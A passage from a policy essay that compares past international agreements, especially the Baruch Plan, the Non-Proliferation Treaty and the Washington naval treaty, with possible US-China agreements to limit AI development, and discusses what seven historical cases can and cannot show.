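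The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, is an exception. It covered services and patents as well as goods and could rule on disputes between its members, yet Congress approved it without a war or a crisis. By then governments had worked under GATT for 47 years, long enough for the habits and interests that Jervis described to form around it. A narrow treaty can therefore give a later organisation some of the support that the war gave the UN, but half a century is far too long to wait for AI governance.

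Which countries have to join also matters. Bretton Woods could start without the Soviet Union, and the League could start without the United States. The Baruch Plan could not work without the Soviet Union, because its purpose was to stop both the Soviets and the Americans from building atomic bombs.

### How much seven cases can prove

Seven cases are far too few to separate the effects of six conditions, especially because the conditions tend to occur together. The Second World War, for example, provided the shared enemy, the clear end point and much of the American lead.

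The choice of cases is also a problem, because people study treaties that succeeded or failed famously and rarely write about drafts that a ministry filed away. Plans that lacked most of the conditions may never have reached a conference, so the table probably makes the conditions look less important than they are. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation and look for evidence in how people reasoned and reacted during the process, since one large shock could have changed the result. The same approach makes sense for the other six cases.

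The world has also changed since these agreements, so even a correct explanation of what happened in 1945 might not apply in 2026. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, warns that comparisons with organisations founded decades ago can underestimate how much has changed. Governments now often extend existing rules and institutions instead of founding new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties.

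### The case most like AI

The Baruch Plan is the closest of these cases to an agreement that would limit what the United States and China build. It also concerned a new technology with civilian and military uses, and would have required two rivals to let each other look inside their most secret facilities. The United States thought it was well ahead, as Trump does now, and the Soviet Union suspected that controls would keep it behind. Deciding who reveals what first would be as awkward with data centres as it was with uranium.

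Some differences make agreement on AI easier. China is months behind the United States in AI models, whereas the Soviet Union was about four years behind in developing the atomic bomb in 1945, so the United States and China could more easily make equal concessions. They also trade heavily with each other and know far more about each other than Truman's and Stalin's governments did.

Other differences that Zaidi and Dafoe list make an agreement on AI harder. Private companies develop AI, and it is already useful across the economy, so limits would cost more. Governments can detect a nuclear test from abroad, but they can't see from outside what a data centre is computing. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack gains little from more, while nobody knows of a point at which a country would gain little from more AI capability. And by 1946 people had seen what happened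 to Hiroshima, whereas AI has not caused a comparable disaster.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better model for a more modest agreement, in which Washington and Beijing would work together to keep the most dangerous capabilities from everybody else. They would have some of the same motives the superpowers had in 1968. But a country needs uranium or plutonium to make a bomb, and inspectors can track both, whereas anybody can copy an open-weight model. China has also promised to spread AI to developing countries, and many of them would see such a treaty as a way to keep them behind.

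The Washington treaty might be the most useful guide to what rivals could limit. Large clusters of AI chips are the nearest thing to battleships, since they are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. If a treaty limited these clusters, developers would probably put their effort into whatever it left out, such as more efficient training, just as the navies turned to cruisers. Governments may also be under less pressure to sign. In 1921 taxpayers were paying for the battleships, so Congress had a reason to want the race to stop. Private investors pay for most AI data centres, and if they decide that the race costs too much, they can stop paying without a treaty.
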